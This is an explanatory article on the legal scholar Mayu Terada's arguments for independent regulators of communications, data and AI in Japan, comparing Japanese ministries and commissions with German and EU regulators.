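# Mayu Terada on independent regulators for digital technology and AI

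## Terada's question and Japan's ministry-centred administration

Mayu Terada is a Japanese legal scholar who studies how the state regulates communications, personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Her field is public law, the law that governs the state and limits its power over citizens. In the preface to her 2020 book on advanced technology and public law, she argues that deciding how a government should regulate a technology and deciding what kind of body should do it are a single problem.

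Terada reasons that every rule needs a body to apply it, whether that is a ministry, an industry association or something in between. If rules have to adapt to fast-changing technology, the organisation responsible for them may have to change too. This is especially true in communications, where the regulator also has to shape policy and reconcile many interests. She concludes that Japan needs new supervisory bodies for advanced technology. She is more guarded about third-party bodies, her term for bodies separate from both the regulated firms and the responsible ministry. She calls for serious thought about whether Japan needs them, how it would create them and where they would sit.

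Terada became interested in independent agencies through her time in Germany and her work on telecommunications law, before she worked on AI. She took her first law degree at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo in 2003, a professional law degree at Keio University in 2006 and a doctorate at Hitotsubashi. The university's profile *TERADA Mayu* also records a stay in 2009–10 at the University of Kassel, in a department for environmental and technology law, and three later stays at Saarland University's Institute of Legal Informatics. She taught at International Christian University in Tokyo from 2012 and returned to Hitotsubashi as a professor in 2022. Her research grants are listed in the entry *寺田 麻佑* in KAKEN, Japan's public database of funded research. The first, in 2012, was for American communications law. A grant for 2014 to 2016 covered EU communications law "with a focus on independent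 agencies", and the next covered EU communications law and administrative organisation. This work led to two books, a study of EU and German communications law in 2017 and the 2020 book, whose title means roughly *The Public Law of Advanced Technology and Regulation*. AI first appeared in the title of one of her own grants in 2022.

### How the ministry-centred model works

In Japan, the same ministry usually makes policy for an industry and regulates it. The constitutional argument for this arrangement is that the Diet, Japan's parliament, can call a minister to account for any regulatory decision. Voters elect the Diet, which chooses a prime minister from among its members, and the prime minister appoints ministers who each head a ministry. The Cabinet stays in office only while it keeps the Diet's confidence, as Tsuji (2016) explains in *Law Making Power in Japan*. A regulator that takes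 no instructions from a minister weakens this accountability, so its supporters have to offer something in return.

Ministries also write most of the laws they later apply. According to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau's *The law-making process*, the ministry that wants a new law prepares the first draft, consults the other ministries concerned and, where necessary, refers the draft to an advisory council or a public hearing. The Bureau, a legal office serving the Cabinet, then examines the text. Tsuji notes that the Bureau's reviewers come from five ministries, including the communications ministry. For 2015, Tsuji counts 66 statutes that passed through this process and 12 that members of the Diet submitted.

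Under a basic rule of Japanese administrative law, which has German roots, officials need authority from a statute before they impose duties on people or restrict their rights. Okitsu (2025), in *An Overview of Japanese Administrative Law*, adds that in practice officials use notices, manuals and guidelines much as if they were law, and that people on the front line sometimes think these documents outweigh the statute. Administrative guidance works in a similar way. An official asks a firm to do something, and the firm usually complies, although it may lawfully refuse. The method is quick and needs no new legislation. But a firm that will need a licence from the same ministry next year has unstated reasons to comply, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it acted voluntarily or was forced.

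### Bureau, commission, council

Japanese law provides for several kinds of public body. In *電波監理委員会の意義・教訓*, a 2011 study from the communications ministry's research institute, Harada (原田) distinguishes them by who makes the decisions. In a ministry, the minister alone holds the legal power to decide, and the bureaus work under that authority. An administrative commission (*gyosei iinkai*) is a board whose members decide jointly, with a degree of independence from the ministry or office to which the commission formally belongs. Some commissions also have limited legislative and judicial functions, issuing binding rules and ruling on disputes. Most commissions are based on Article 3 of the National Government Organisation Act or on the parallel statute for the Cabinet Office.

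An advisory council, under Article 8 of the same Act, has much less power. It investigates a question and gives an opinion, but the minister usually decides. For some decisions the law requires a council vote that binds the ministry, though even then the council does not administer the field. Japan has many councils and very few commissions. In 2011 Harada counted four commissions under ministries and two under the Cabinet Office, one of which was the Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection authority, was created later.

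### One ministry for communications

The ministry-centred model is especially clear in communications. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications both made policy for the industry and regulated it until January 2001, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications took over both tasks. This double role became a practical problem after 1985, when the government privatised its telephone monopoly, NTT, and opened the market to competitors. The ministry now had to guarantee fair terms between the dominant NTT and its new rivals while planning the growth of the whole industry. In 1996 NTT itself asked for a neutral public body, separate from the policymakers, to mediate between operators over the terms for connecting their networks. Two years later a research group proposed an independent commission for much the same purpose.

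The evidence from broadcasting goes further back. Murakami (村上), in *戦後日本における放送規制の展開* (2015), a doctoral thesis on postwar Japanese broadcasting regulation, points out that most major countries have a commission regulate broadcasting, whereas Japan has left it to a minister for all but a short period. Japanese regulation looks mild on paper, as no government had ever suspended or revoked a broadcaster's licence over a programme. From the late 1980s the ministry used administrative guidance instead, with no clear standard for when a programme would prompt it.

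Murakami finds stronger influence outside the formal channels. Between the 1960s and the early 1990s, the ruling party and the ministry often informally arranged for rival licence applicants to merge into one company. These dealings created close ties, and in the 1960s and early 1970s the ruling party repeatedly used informal pressure to affect programmes on contested political subjects. This history supports Terada's premise well, because most of it does not appear in the statutes. It is weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because the leverage came from the power to grant licences, which a commission would also hold.

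### The Radio Regulatory Commission, 1950 to 1952

Japan once put communications under a commission. In 1949 the Ministry of Telecommunications ran the telephone service and also supervised the airwaves through a subordinate Radio Agency. The Allied occupation authorities wanted these two functions separated. According to JACAR, Japan's digital archive of historical government records, the head of their communications section told the government that June that an independent commission would be preferable, and General MacArthur, the supreme commander, gave the instruction himself in December. The Radio Regulatory Commission began work on 1 June 1950 as an external organ of the Prime Minister's Office.

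Its founding statute, which Nagoya University's *電波監理委員会設置法* (1950) reproduces in Japanese and English, went to some lengths to keep politics and industry at a distance:

- The prime minister appointed a chairman and six commissioners for six-year terms, with the consent of both Houses of the Diet. No more than three of the seven could belong to the same party.
- Members of the Diet could not serve. Nor could party officers, broadcasters or makers and sellers of radio equipment, including anyone who had held such a position within the previous year.
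- The prime minister could dismiss a member for incapacity or misconduct, but again only with the consent of both Houses.
- The commission made its own regulations, held hearings on complaints against its decisions, opened its minutes to the public and reported to the Diet every year.

The commission's distance from the government was limited. Its first chairman was a former vice-minister of communications, and its vice-chairman had previously headed radio administration. Harada also writes that the statutes of other commissions used the word *shokatsu*, which signals a loose link to the Cabinet. The government's Administrative Management Agency kept the word out of this commission's statute because the agency did not want the chain of command to look weak.

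The commission lasted 26 months. According to JACAR, the government abolished it on 1 August 1952 and moved its work to a new bureau in the Ministry of Posts. The usual explanation is that Japan was discarding an American import as the occupation ended, and this has some truth. In May 1951 General Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, allowed the government to revise occupation-era ordinances. That August an advisory committee recommended abolishing commissions as a general rule. It argued that Japanese conditions did not call for them, that they had grown too large, and that they blurred responsibility and worked inefficiently when a task required the state to actively pursue a goal. It would have kept commissions mainly for reactive work that calls for careful and impartial judgment.

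But Harada shows that the campaign against commissions began before Ridgway's statement. Government review bodies had been warning against them since 1948. In April 1950, about six weeks before the radio commission opened, one reported that matters for which the Cabinet answers to the Diet should not be left to independent boards. The radio commission's size must have counted against it too. It had some 3,458 staff, more than twice as many as the next largest commission, and most of them did technical work such as monitoring and inspection. Government inspectors who visited in July 1951 concluded that an ordinary ministry could now take over, because the commission had put its basic standards in place and completed the difficult licensing of the first private broadcasters.

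These objections concerned the body's form. The inspectors found little fault with its decisions, and its hearing procedure survived after it was abolished, in the Radio Regulatory Council, an advisory body attached to the ministry. So the episode is poor evidence that an independent communications regulator fails in Japan, though it does show how vulnerable such a regulator is when the Cabinet that has to work with it never wanted it.

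In September 1997 a government reform council proposed a communications and broadcasting commission in its interim report, then dropped it. The Democratic Party revived the idea before it won the 2009 election, promising a commission modelled on the American Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but by the end of 2010 a ministry forum had only set out the arguments on both sides. The Ministry of Posts had opposed the change in 1997, arguing that commissions were an exception in a system of Cabinet government, that rapid technical change and international competition called for strategic, agile action by the state, and that one minister could act faster than a board in a disaster. Harada adds that a commission would struggle to work with other ministries, win budgets and find people who were both expert and independent, and that American presidents have reportedly treated even the FCC as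 if it were under their command. The study comes from inside the ministry that would have lost the work, though Harada presents these opinions as personal.

The ministry and Terada both observe that the technology moves too fast for settled arrangements. The ministry took this as a reason to keep power with a minister, while Terada sees it as a reason to reconsider the organisation itself. A minister can probably redirect industrial policy faster than any board can, but that speed is less useful to a regulator that has to judge a technical dispute or decide whether a broadcaster has been fair.

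### Officials and their political masters

The ministry-centred model also depends on who works in the ministries and whom they answer to. Terada took part in a group research project on policy systems and the civil service from 2013 to 2016. In 2019 she published a peer-reviewed article, "The Changing Nature of Bureaucracy and Governing Structure in Japan", in the *Washington International Law Journal* (volume 28, pages 431 to 460, according to KAKEN).

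Other accounts of those years describe a marked shift of power from the ministries to the political centre. *Japan's Problematic Administrative Reform* treats 2014 as the end of a two-decade reform drive. That year, the government created the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs and put senior officials under unified management. The bureau nominates candidates for some 600 executive posts, and the Tokyo Foundation, a policy institute, suggests that officials are shifting their loyalty from their ministries to the Prime Minister's Office. The foundation also credits the stronger centre with breaking down barriers between ministries and overcoming vested interests, most visibly when Japan joined negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. SGI's *Japan Report* (2019), part of an international series rating how countries are governed, mentions concerns that tighter political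 control has harmed the civil service's neutrality and professionalism. These accounts are informed commentary and do not measure how any regulatory decision changed.

Even so, the shift matters to the choice of regulator, because one older argument for regulation by ministry was that long-serving officials would apply the rules steadily whoever was in power. That argument is weaker if the top officials owe their promotion to the Prime Minister's Office.

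Expertise is a separate problem that an independent board would not solve. Career officials stay in one organisation for 26.7 years on average, about twice as long as in the United States, but they change jobs within it every few years. CSIS's *Transforming Japan's Bureaucratic System* describes a system designed to produce generalists, and a new commission that borrowed its staff from the ministries would be staffed by the same generalists. In the 2020 book, Terada presents the administrative commission as a possible way for the state to gain expert judgment, but adds that it will work only if civil servants become more expert themselves.

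## Independence, expertise and accountability of a regulator

A regulator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Tomohiko Tatsumi (2022), in *領域特定規制を担う行政組織について*, a study of German utility regulation, separates four meanings of the word:

- Regulation apart from ownership. A state that privatises a telephone company often keeps some of the shares, and it may then regulate gently to protect their value. To prevent this, it can put the shares and the rules in different hands and restrict the movement of staff and information between them. In August 2022 Japanese public bodies still held 34.86% of NTT.
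- Distance from firms. A regulator deals with the same few companies for years, and they often know more about the business than it does. It may end up serving them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Bans on outside jobs help, and so do decisions by a board, because one captured member cannot decide alone.
- Freedom from political influence. Ministers cannot tell the regulator how to decide a case or dismiss its head over an unwelcome decision, and the regulator has its own budget.
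- Separation from the competition authority. A competition authority protects competition that already exists, while a utility regulator often has to create it in a market that one network owner dominates. German lawyers have therefore seen value in keeping the two apart.

Tatsumi wants anyone who proposes a Japanese commission to say which of these they need, which of them a commission would provide by itself, and what else the rest would require. For example, a law that frees a board from ministerial instructions does not affect the state's shares in NTT.

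Independence differs from expertise, which is what the regulator knows, and from impartiality, which is whether it treats the parties alike. A ministry with good engineers can be expert without being independent, and a commission that no minister can instruct may still favour the industry its members came from.

### Terada's four premises

Terada makes her case mainly in chapters 1 and 3 of the 2020 book. Chapter 1 sets the administrative commission beside self-regulation and co-regulation, in which an industry body writes or applies rules under public supervision, as ways to bring expertise into the regulation of AI. Chapter 3 turns to communications and broadcasting, and gives four reasons to look beyond the ministry:

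1. The field calls for technical judgement that bodies under the Cabinet may be unable to supply.
2. Regulation touches freedom of expression and the democratic process, so the regulator has to be politically neutral.
3. The services are complex and involve many actors, whose interests someone has to coordinate.
4. That coordination has to be transparent.

She concludes from these that Japan should consider changing the organisation's form, possibly making it independent. She took a firmer position the year before in *Administrative Organizations and the Development of Advanced Technology* (2019), concluding that an independent regulator "will be necessary" as AI and big data develop.

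The premise about technical judgement supports independence least. In *独立行政委員会の設置根拠に関する考察*, a study of the legal grounds for commissions, Sakamoto (坂本) observes that most modern administration needs specialist knowledge, and that ministries usually bring it in through advisory councils. A commission has one advantage, since its members serve fixed terms while career officials change jobs every few years. But a ministry could also create specialist careers. Terada's own condition, that a commission will work only if civil servants become more expert, also suggests that independence alone does not provide expertise.

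Political neutrality does require independence for judgements about political speech, though hardly at all for work on radio interference or handset standards. However able the officials are, they answer to a minister whose party has a stake in what broadcasters say about it. Open procedure would expose pressure from the minister but leave the minister in charge.

Coordination requires a body with authority across ministries, but that body need not be independent. Sakamoto gives the example of the Consumer Affairs Agency, which the government created to bring together consumer policy from several ministries. The agency has a single head and does expert work that spans ministries. A commission might find coordination harder, because it has no minister to argue for it in Cabinet.

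Transparency depends mostly on procedure. Japanese ministries already have to consult the public on draft regulations, and the Diet could also require them to publish their meetings with firms. But procedural rules cannot easily cover informal contact. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, critics attacked the opaque dealings between government agencies and the nuclear industry (Pempel 2012). The nuclear safety regulator then belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Publishing more minutes would not have changed that, and in 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety regulation to a commission. This supports keeping regulators at a distance from firms, which Terada's four premises do not separate from political neutrality.

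### A programme that criticises the government

Suppose that shortly before an election, a private television station broadcasts a documentary accusing the prime minister of hiding a scandal. The Broadcasting Act requires programmes to be politically fair, and a member of the ruling party complains that the documentary broke this rule.

The communications minister currently holds the legal power to respond, but also sits in the Cabinet that the documentary attacked. A formal penalty would be unprecedented, so the ministry is more likely to ask the station for an explanation and then send administrative guidance. That gives the station little to challenge in court, and it must renew its licence every five years. However, in February 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, told the Diet that she could not rule out an order to stop transmission if a broadcaster repeatedly broke the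 fairness rule.

Under a commission, the minister could complain like anyone else but could not open or close the case. Commissioners with fixed terms would hear the station, vote and give reasons. They too would control the licence and might still find the documentary unfair, but the people it criticised would not be judging it, and the station could contest the decision and the reasons for it. The result would be much the same as before if the prime minister filled every vacancy with allies, or if the commissioners settled matters by private telephone call instead of holding a hearing.

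Courts may not protect viewers from ministerial pressure on broadcasters. In 2019 Terada published a note on a case about the minister's orders and requests to NHK, the public broadcaster, concerning its international service. According to KAKEN, the plaintiffs argued that these infringed their right to receive information, and the court rejected their claims against both the state and NHK.

### The Cabinet's executive power

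Article 65 of the Constitution vests executive power in the Cabinet. A commission exercises some of that power without taking the Cabinet's instructions, which makes the worry about accountability to the Diet a constitutional objection.

Sakamoto sets out two standard replies. The government argues that the Cabinet still has some control over a commission's appointments, budget and accounts, and can answer to the Diet through these. Most constitutional scholars argue that Article 65 does not require the Cabinet to direct every administrative act. In their view, a commission may do work that calls for political neutrality as long as the Diet has ultimate control. It may also decide disputes as a court does, because the Diet should not control such decisions anyway.

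Appointments and budgets make a commission accountable, but a hostile government would also use them to bring it under control. Staggered terms and requiring both Houses to approve appointments reduce this danger, though less so when one party holds a majority in both.

Under both replies, each commission still needs a good reason. Lawyers usually offer four: political neutrality, court-like procedure, technical expertise and the balancing of interests. Sakamoto argues that only the first two can justify a commission by themselves, since ordinary ministries also need expertise and balance interests. Katsuya Uga, a leading administrative lawyer whom Sakamoto cites, is stricter and treats court-like procedure as only a supporting reason. By either standard, two of Terada's premises, technical judgement and coordination, cannot by themselves justify a commission under Article 65, so her case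 depends heavily on neutrality.

The constitutional scholar Masahiro Sogabe has defended the independence of the Fair Trade Commission by arguing that governments and parliaments tend to prefer short-term measures, while competition serves a long-term public interest. On this view, the legislature may entrust that interest to a body outside the Cabinet. Sakamoto suggests that similar reasoning might fit data protection and nuclear safety, but does not claim that governments are short-sighted about data. The argument would suit technology regulation well, but it needs limits because almost any ministry can claim to serve long-term interests.

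Terada also wants the Diet to debate basic policy on advanced technology, even while the risks remain uncertain, because the rules may shape Japan's technical standing and people's daily lives. This suggests a workable division of labour in which the Diet settles the aims and main trade-offs in statute and a commission applies them to particular cases. It would work less well if the Diet passed only a vague framework, because an unelected commission would then be making basic policy.

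### The substantial evidence rule

The substantial evidence rule, which Japan took from American law, also makes a commission harder to hold accountable in court. In an ordinary suit against an administrative decision, the judge weighs the evidence afresh, but under this rule the judge must accept the commission's findings of fact if the evidence the commission had could reasonably support them.

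Suppose a commission finds that a network operator deliberately slowed a rival's traffic, but a judge who reads the same technical logs thinks an equipment fault is more likely. The judge could reject the finding in an ordinary suit, but under the rule must accept it if a reasonable person could have drawn it from the logs. The judge still decides what the law means.

Terada has written a reference entry on the rule, and a supplement to chapter 3 of her book compares several Japanese laws that contain it or once did. She uses them to strengthen the case for commissions, since an expert board is of little use if a generalist judge then redoes its work. The drawback is that the losing party gets only one full chance to contest the facts, possibly before the same body that brought the case. Article 76 of the Constitution bars executive bodies from making final judicial decisions, so the court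 has to keep the power to decide whether the evidence was substantial.

Critics complained that the Fair Trade Commission acted as both prosecutor and judge. In a 2013 amendment that took effect in 2015, the Diet abolished the commission's hearings and, with them, the substantial evidence rule. The rule remains in the Radio Act, under which courts defer to facts found by the Radio Regulatory Council, the ministry's advisory body. This deference therefore depends more on a careful, trial-like hearing than on independence, and a new commission without such hearings would have a weak case for it.

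### The Personal Information Protection Commission

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) is a practical test of these arguments. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight members with the consent of both Houses.

Japan first considered an independent data protection regulator when it wrote its 2003 data protection law, but rejected the idea. The government wanted ministers to supervise the industries they already knew. It argued that a new authority would duplicate the ministries' work and conflict with administrative reform. The opposition feared collusion between ministries and firms, and said freedom of expression needed a neutral supervisor. It proposed a commission in a rival bill, which failed.

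The government changed its mind because of My Number, the national identification number. The state would now hold sensitive tax and welfare data under a single number, and a minister could hardly be a credible watchdog over other ministers. A commission for this data alone opened in January 2014. Two years later the government turned it into the PPC and extended its work to personal data in general. Sakamoto finds the reasoning for this extension much weaker. Officials cited expertise, consistent enforcement across industries and the need to match foreign practice, but did not explain why supervising private firms required political independence. They also dropped plans for a dispute-settlement function.

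Terada and the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura wrote two papers in 2015 on the earlier commission, one on its legal position as an administrative commission and the other comparing it with foreign counterparts. In *Personal Information Protection Commission as a Third-Party Institution* (2016), they examined the new PPC's independence, functions and powers. They looked at what it discussed in its meetings and how foreign authorities regarded it.

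In 2021 Japan created the Digital Agency, headed by the prime minister, to drive the digitisation of government. The PPC's secretariat (2022) explained that public bodies would inevitably handle more data, so an independent regulator had to supervise them as well as private firms. This reason had been missing in 2015. The Diet merged three data protection statutes into one and put both sectors under the PPC, with local governments following in 2023. Nakata (2022) points out that the merger was incomplete because the law kept most of the existing differences between public and private duties. Terada addressed the subject that year in an article on the Digital Agency and the supervision of personal data use.

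The PPC has weaker powers over ministries than over private firms, although its independence matters most when it oversees the government. It can advise a firm, make a recommendation and then issue a binding order, and a company that disobeys the order faces a criminal fine of up to 100 million yen. Under the general data protection law, it can inspect a ministry and make recommendations but cannot issue orders. It can issue them only where My Number data is involved. An early test came in 2023, after the Digital Agency's registration scheme linked some people's My Number to other people's bank accounts. The PPC inspected the agency and that September issued guidance, the mildest of its formal measures. This showed that it was willing to act against a body under the prime minister, but a single mild case is little evidence of how it would behave in a more serious conflict.

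The PPC also could not impose administrative fines in its first ten years. Kuroda, Uehara and Sasaki (2025) describe how it set up a separate panel in July 2024 to discuss fines and collective lawsuits, because views had not yet converged. The panel met seven times and reported that December. In June 2025 the Cabinet called for an early conclusion on amending the law, and the PPC's reform policy of January 2026 was meant to prepare a bill. The commission can decide cases independently of ministers, but it needs the government and the Diet to give it stronger sanctions.

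The PPC has a better record on transparency. Horibe (2019), its first chair and a long-standing advocate of such a body, notes that in principle the PPC publishes the information it creates or acquires. When it consulted on reform in 2024, it received 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations and individuals and published them that September, which a ministry could also have done.

Tatsumi notes that the PPC's predecessor was mainly meant to implement policy, whereas the PPC drafts the government's basic policy on personal data and many now expect it to lead. In the 1990s, the communications ministry argued for keeping policy and enforcement together under a minister. The PPC weakens that argument because it combines them outside a ministry. Its policy role also makes the Article 65 question harder, since a body that writes policy has less claim to be neutral.

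### Two platform laws

Japan has tried both forms of regulator on large online platforms, and its laws put this kind of firm under two different authorities. Terada wrote two articles on platform regulation in 2021, one of them about aligning the rules for data, platforms and AI across countries.

The economy ministry enforces a transparency law that took effect in February 2021. It covers the largest online shopping malls, app stores and, since 2022, digital advertising businesses, including those of Amazon, Apple, Google and Rakuten. The firms must disclose their terms to the businesses that use them, give notice of changes and report each year on how they handle complaints. The minister publishes an assessment of the reports and can recommend improvements, then order a firm to meet its disclosure duties. The law leaves firms much freedom to design their own procedures. The minister refers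 suspected breaches of competition law to the Fair Trade Commission.

The smartphone software law, which came fully into force in December 2025, is much stricter. It bars designated firms from blocking rival app stores or forcing developers to use the firm's payment system. The Fair Trade Commission designated Apple, its Japanese subsidiary iTunes and Google in March 2025. It can order a firm to stop a practice and, for the most serious breaches, charge it 20% of the relevant sales, or 30% for a repeat offence. The commission has a chair and four members, who by law exercise their powers independently. In April 2025 the commission had already used the general competition law to order Google to stop imposing certain terms on makers of Android phones.

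Independence does not explain the whole difference between the ministry and the commission. The Diet gave the ministry a weak law and the commission a strong one, and a minister could collect a 20% charge too. Independence may still matter, because a commission is better placed to resist lobbying and diplomatic pressure over American companies. But the smartphone law allows restrictions that protect security, privacy or children, so competition lawyers need engineers to help them judge technical claims about malware, as Terada's condition would suggest.

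By choosing the Fair Trade Commission, Japan gained a politically independent regulator but also went against the German preference for separating sector regulators from competition authorities. For online speech, the regulator is instead the communications minister, whose ministry enforces a law that has required large platforms since April 2025 to respond promptly to requests to remove harmful posts. The platforms still decide what to remove, which limits the ministry's influence. Even so, Terada's neutrality argument for an independent regulator is stronger for online speech than for app stores.

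## What Terada draws from German and EU regulators

Terada takes many of her foreign examples from Germany and the European Union. They range from an agency that decides cases with some independence from both ministers and firms to an office within the European Commission. In her 2020 book, she uses such examples as reference points for redesigning Japanese administration, not as models to copy.

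### The Federal Network Agency

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) regulates telecommunications, post, electricity, gas and rail. It grew out of a telecommunications and postal regulator set up in 1998, when Germany opened its telephone market to full competition. Since May 2024 it has also coordinated German enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms. In Japan, the ministers for communications, the economy and transport divide responsibility for regulating the same sectors.

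The agency belongs to the economics ministry and has a single president. But panels called ruling chambers (*Beschlusskammern*) make its most important decisions, voting after a court-like procedure. Tatsumi counted 11 of them in July 2022. The president's chamber deals with scarce radio spectrum, while others handle wholesale telecommunications, postal prices, power grids and railways.

The agency regulates the rent that Deutsche Telekom, the former monopoly, may charge rivals for the line into a customer's home. According to the Japanese communications ministry's profile of Germany, the monthly price for the longer type of line has been €10.65 since July 2022 and will rise to €11.08 in July 2027. The federal government and its development bank together held 28.3% of Deutsche Telekom in September 2025, so a minister who set this price would be deciding how much a partly state-owned company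 earns from its competitors.

A council proposes the agency's president. It has 16 members from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and 16 from the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The federal government then nominates the candidate, and the federal president appoints them. This gives the opposition and the states a voice, but the choice is still political. Klaus Müller, the current head, is a former Green state minister who took office in 2022, when a Green also ran the economics ministry.

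Ministers keep some influence after the appointment. They must confirm the internal rules that set up the agency's departments and chambers. The telecommunications act also requires any ministerial instructions to be published in the Federal Gazette, which implies that ministers may issue them. Tatsumi reports that German lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. On one reading, a minister may issue general instructions but not direct the outcome of a case. Other lawyers value the publication rule because it makes political influence visible, whereas Japanese administrative guidance often does not.

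EU law has steadily reduced this influence. In 2002 it required only that telecommunications regulators be impartial and transparent. A 2009 amendment barred them from taking instructions in their core tasks, protected their heads from arbitrary dismissal and gave them separate annual budgets. Since 2018, governments have also had to choose the heads for their expertise through an open procedure and appoint them for at least three years.

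Terada covered the agency in her 2017 book. The agency supports her premises about technical judgement and transparency, because its specialists decide by a visible procedure. Japan could adopt the chambers without creating a full commission, but chambers inside a ministry would still need protection from the minister.

The EU's reasons for independence would not transfer so easily to Japan. Tatsumi warns that the EU wants independent regulators partly to stop member states from favouring their own companies and dividing the single market, a concern Japan does not have. He is also cautious about the agency's wide remit. A regulator of several industries is less likely to become close to any one of them, but the German departments and chambers keep those industries largely separate.

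### *Commission v Germany*

The EU Court of Justice strengthened the agency's independence in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided on 2 September 2021. The relevant part of the case concerned a German law that let the federal government set by ordinance, with the Bundesrat's consent, the methods for calculating charges for using electricity and gas networks. The agency then applied these methods to each network operator. The European Commission argued that EU energy directives reserved the choice of method for the regulator, and the Court agreed.

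Germany relied on the democratic principle in its constitution, which normally requires a chain from voters through ministers to officials, as Japan's ministry-centred model does. An agency that sets its own methods without instructions breaks the link between ministers and officials. The Court replied that democracy allows public authorities outside the ministerial hierarchy, as long as they obey the law and answer to the courts. Parliament or the government may still appoint their heads, and the government may issue general policy guidelines. But neither may take over a task that EU law gives to the regulator.

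Critics say this weakens democratic control, and they have a stronger case on rule-making than on individual decisions. When a chamber decides what one company may charge, it applies an existing standard, and the company can go to court. But the choice of method shifts large costs between households, factories and regions, and the directives give the regulator considerable discretion. Since Germany changed its energy law in December 2023, the agency has set the methods itself. It has to consult and give reasons, but voters cannot remove its president, and the Bundesrat has lost its veto.

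The judgment is an awkward precedent for Terada because she wants the Diet to debate basic policy on advanced technology. It also rests on EU law, which overrides German law. Japan has no comparable outside authority, so the Diet would have to create an independent regulator itself and defend it under Article 65 of the Constitution. The Court was interpreting energy directives, so it did not settle what instructions ministers may give the agency on telecommunications.

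### Youth protection in the media

In chapter 3 of her 2020 book, Terada also uses Germany's system for protecting minors in the media to show that Japan could have an independent third-party body for communications, including broadcasting. She presents this as a possibility and does not propose adopting the German rules.

The German constitution leaves broadcasting to the 16 states. *The Media Authorities*, by die medienanstalten, describes how 14 state media authorities supervise private broadcasting and online media and cooperate through joint commissions. They are independent of the state governments and receive 1.9% of the broadcasting fee, so they do not depend on a minister for their budget. One of the joint commissions, the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), monitors content for possible harm to children.

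Since a treaty between the states took effect in April 2003, the system has worked through co-regulation:

1. A broadcaster or online service assesses its own content and keeps harmful material away from children, for example by showing it late at night.
2. The firm can submit difficult cases to an industry self-regulation body, such as the FSF for television or the FSM for online services. The KJM certifies these bodies, whose examiners must be independent and expert.
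3. If a broadcaster submits a programme beforehand and follows the ruling, the KJM may intervene only if the self-regulation body exceeded the legal limits of its discretion. Online services that belong to a certified body have similar protection, and the KJM normally has to take a complaint to that body first.
4. If a broadcaster bypasses the body or ignores its ruling, the KJM can judge the content itself. The responsible state media authority then carries out the decision and can impose a fine of up to €500,000.

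Suppose a private channel wants to show a violent crime film at 8 p.m. and the FSF's examiners allow it only after 10 p.m. If the channel waits until 10, the KJM cannot punish it merely because its own members would have preferred 11, so the channel has a good reason to use the FSF. The FSF has a reason to be strict enough because the KJM can withdraw the FSF's certification.

The KJM has twelve members. Six are directors of state media authorities, and state and federal youth protection authorities name the other six. No member may take instructions. Government therefore has some role in the system, but a minister cannot decide a case. The industry contributes its knowledge but does not have the final word.

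Japan already has something like the second step. NHK and the commercial broadcasters set up the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization (BPO) in 2003, and one of its committees deals with programmes for young people. But the only authority above the BPO is the communications minister. In 2015 the BPO publicly criticised the ministry for giving NHK administrative guidance over a current affairs programme. A supervising commission on the German model could give the BPO's rulings legal weight and keep the minister out of such disputes.

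Japan would have to find substitutes for federalism and a separate source of money, on which German distance from the state partly depends. The German commission deals with harm to children, on which psychologists and teachers can offer evidence. It is much harder to judge whether a documentary about the prime minister is politically fair, and the BPO might lose some of its freedom if a public body had to certify it. The German example is therefore more convincing for age limits than for the political neutrality that Terada's case depends on.

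### Networks of regulators

The EU also needs its national regulators to apply common rules in a similar way. NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, describes a 2009 reform that made telecommunications regulators more independent of their governments. The reform also created the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), which consists of representatives of those regulators. The communications ministry's *欧州連合（EU）* explains that BEREC and the European Commission can both comment on a national regulator's draft measures.

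A regulator that wants to control a dominant operator's prices first sends its draft to the European Commission. If the Commission has serious doubts, BEREC gives an expert opinion. The Commission can block a finding that a company is dominant, but for most remedies it can only recommend changes. This puts outside pressure on a regulator that is too close to its national operator.

BEREC can also act as a check on the Commission. In 2022 Commission officials supported a telecommunications industry proposal to make websites and apps pay broadband companies for delivering their traffic. Seven member states, 54 members of the European Parliament and 34 civil society groups wrote letters of concern, and the Commission delayed the plan. BEREC then reported that it had found "no evidence" to justify such payments, according to van Schewick (2022), a Stanford law professor and a prominent opponent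 of them. The report came too late to cause the delay, but it made the proposal harder to defend on its merits.

Terada and Itakura (2015) examined BEREC's organisation, its budget and its relationship with the Commission. They returned to BEREC in a 2017 paper on open internet policy. Terada's 2020 book calls the EU's experience useful for Japan's debate on network neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all traffic alike, though she accepts that countries may approach this differently. Japanese law on the secrecy of communications already limits what operators can do with traffic. Japan also has a single national regulator, so it doesn't need a body to reconcile 27 of them. It could still copy the practice of publishing opinions from experts whom the policymaking ministry did not appoint.

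Data protection authorities have the strongest guarantee of independence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires them to act with "complete independence", without taking outside instructions and with their own staff and budgets. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU base leads the investigation. The others can object, and a board of all the authorities settles the dispute. In 2023 this board required Ireland's authority to fine Meta, although the authority had not planned to. The fine was €1.2 billion, and the inquiry had taken almost three years.

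KAKEN lists a 2018 paper by Terada and Itakura on how these authorities are organised and enforce the law. In *欧州データ空間（European Data Space）戦略にみる EU データ主権強化の法的側面と課題からみる日本への示唆* (2025), they write that the GDPR influenced Japan's decision to create the PPC. But the PPC opened in January 2016, three months before the EU adopted the GDPR, so any influence must have come from the drafts and from earlier EU law.

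The link has strengthened since then. In 2019 the EU and Japan recognised each other's data protection as equivalent, which lets companies transfer personal data freely between them. The EU must consider whether a country has an effective independent regulator before granting such recognition, and can withdraw the recognition later. A Japanese government that weakened the PPC would therefore put these transfers at risk. Japan faces no similar foreign pressure to have an independent regulator for telecommunications or broadcasting.

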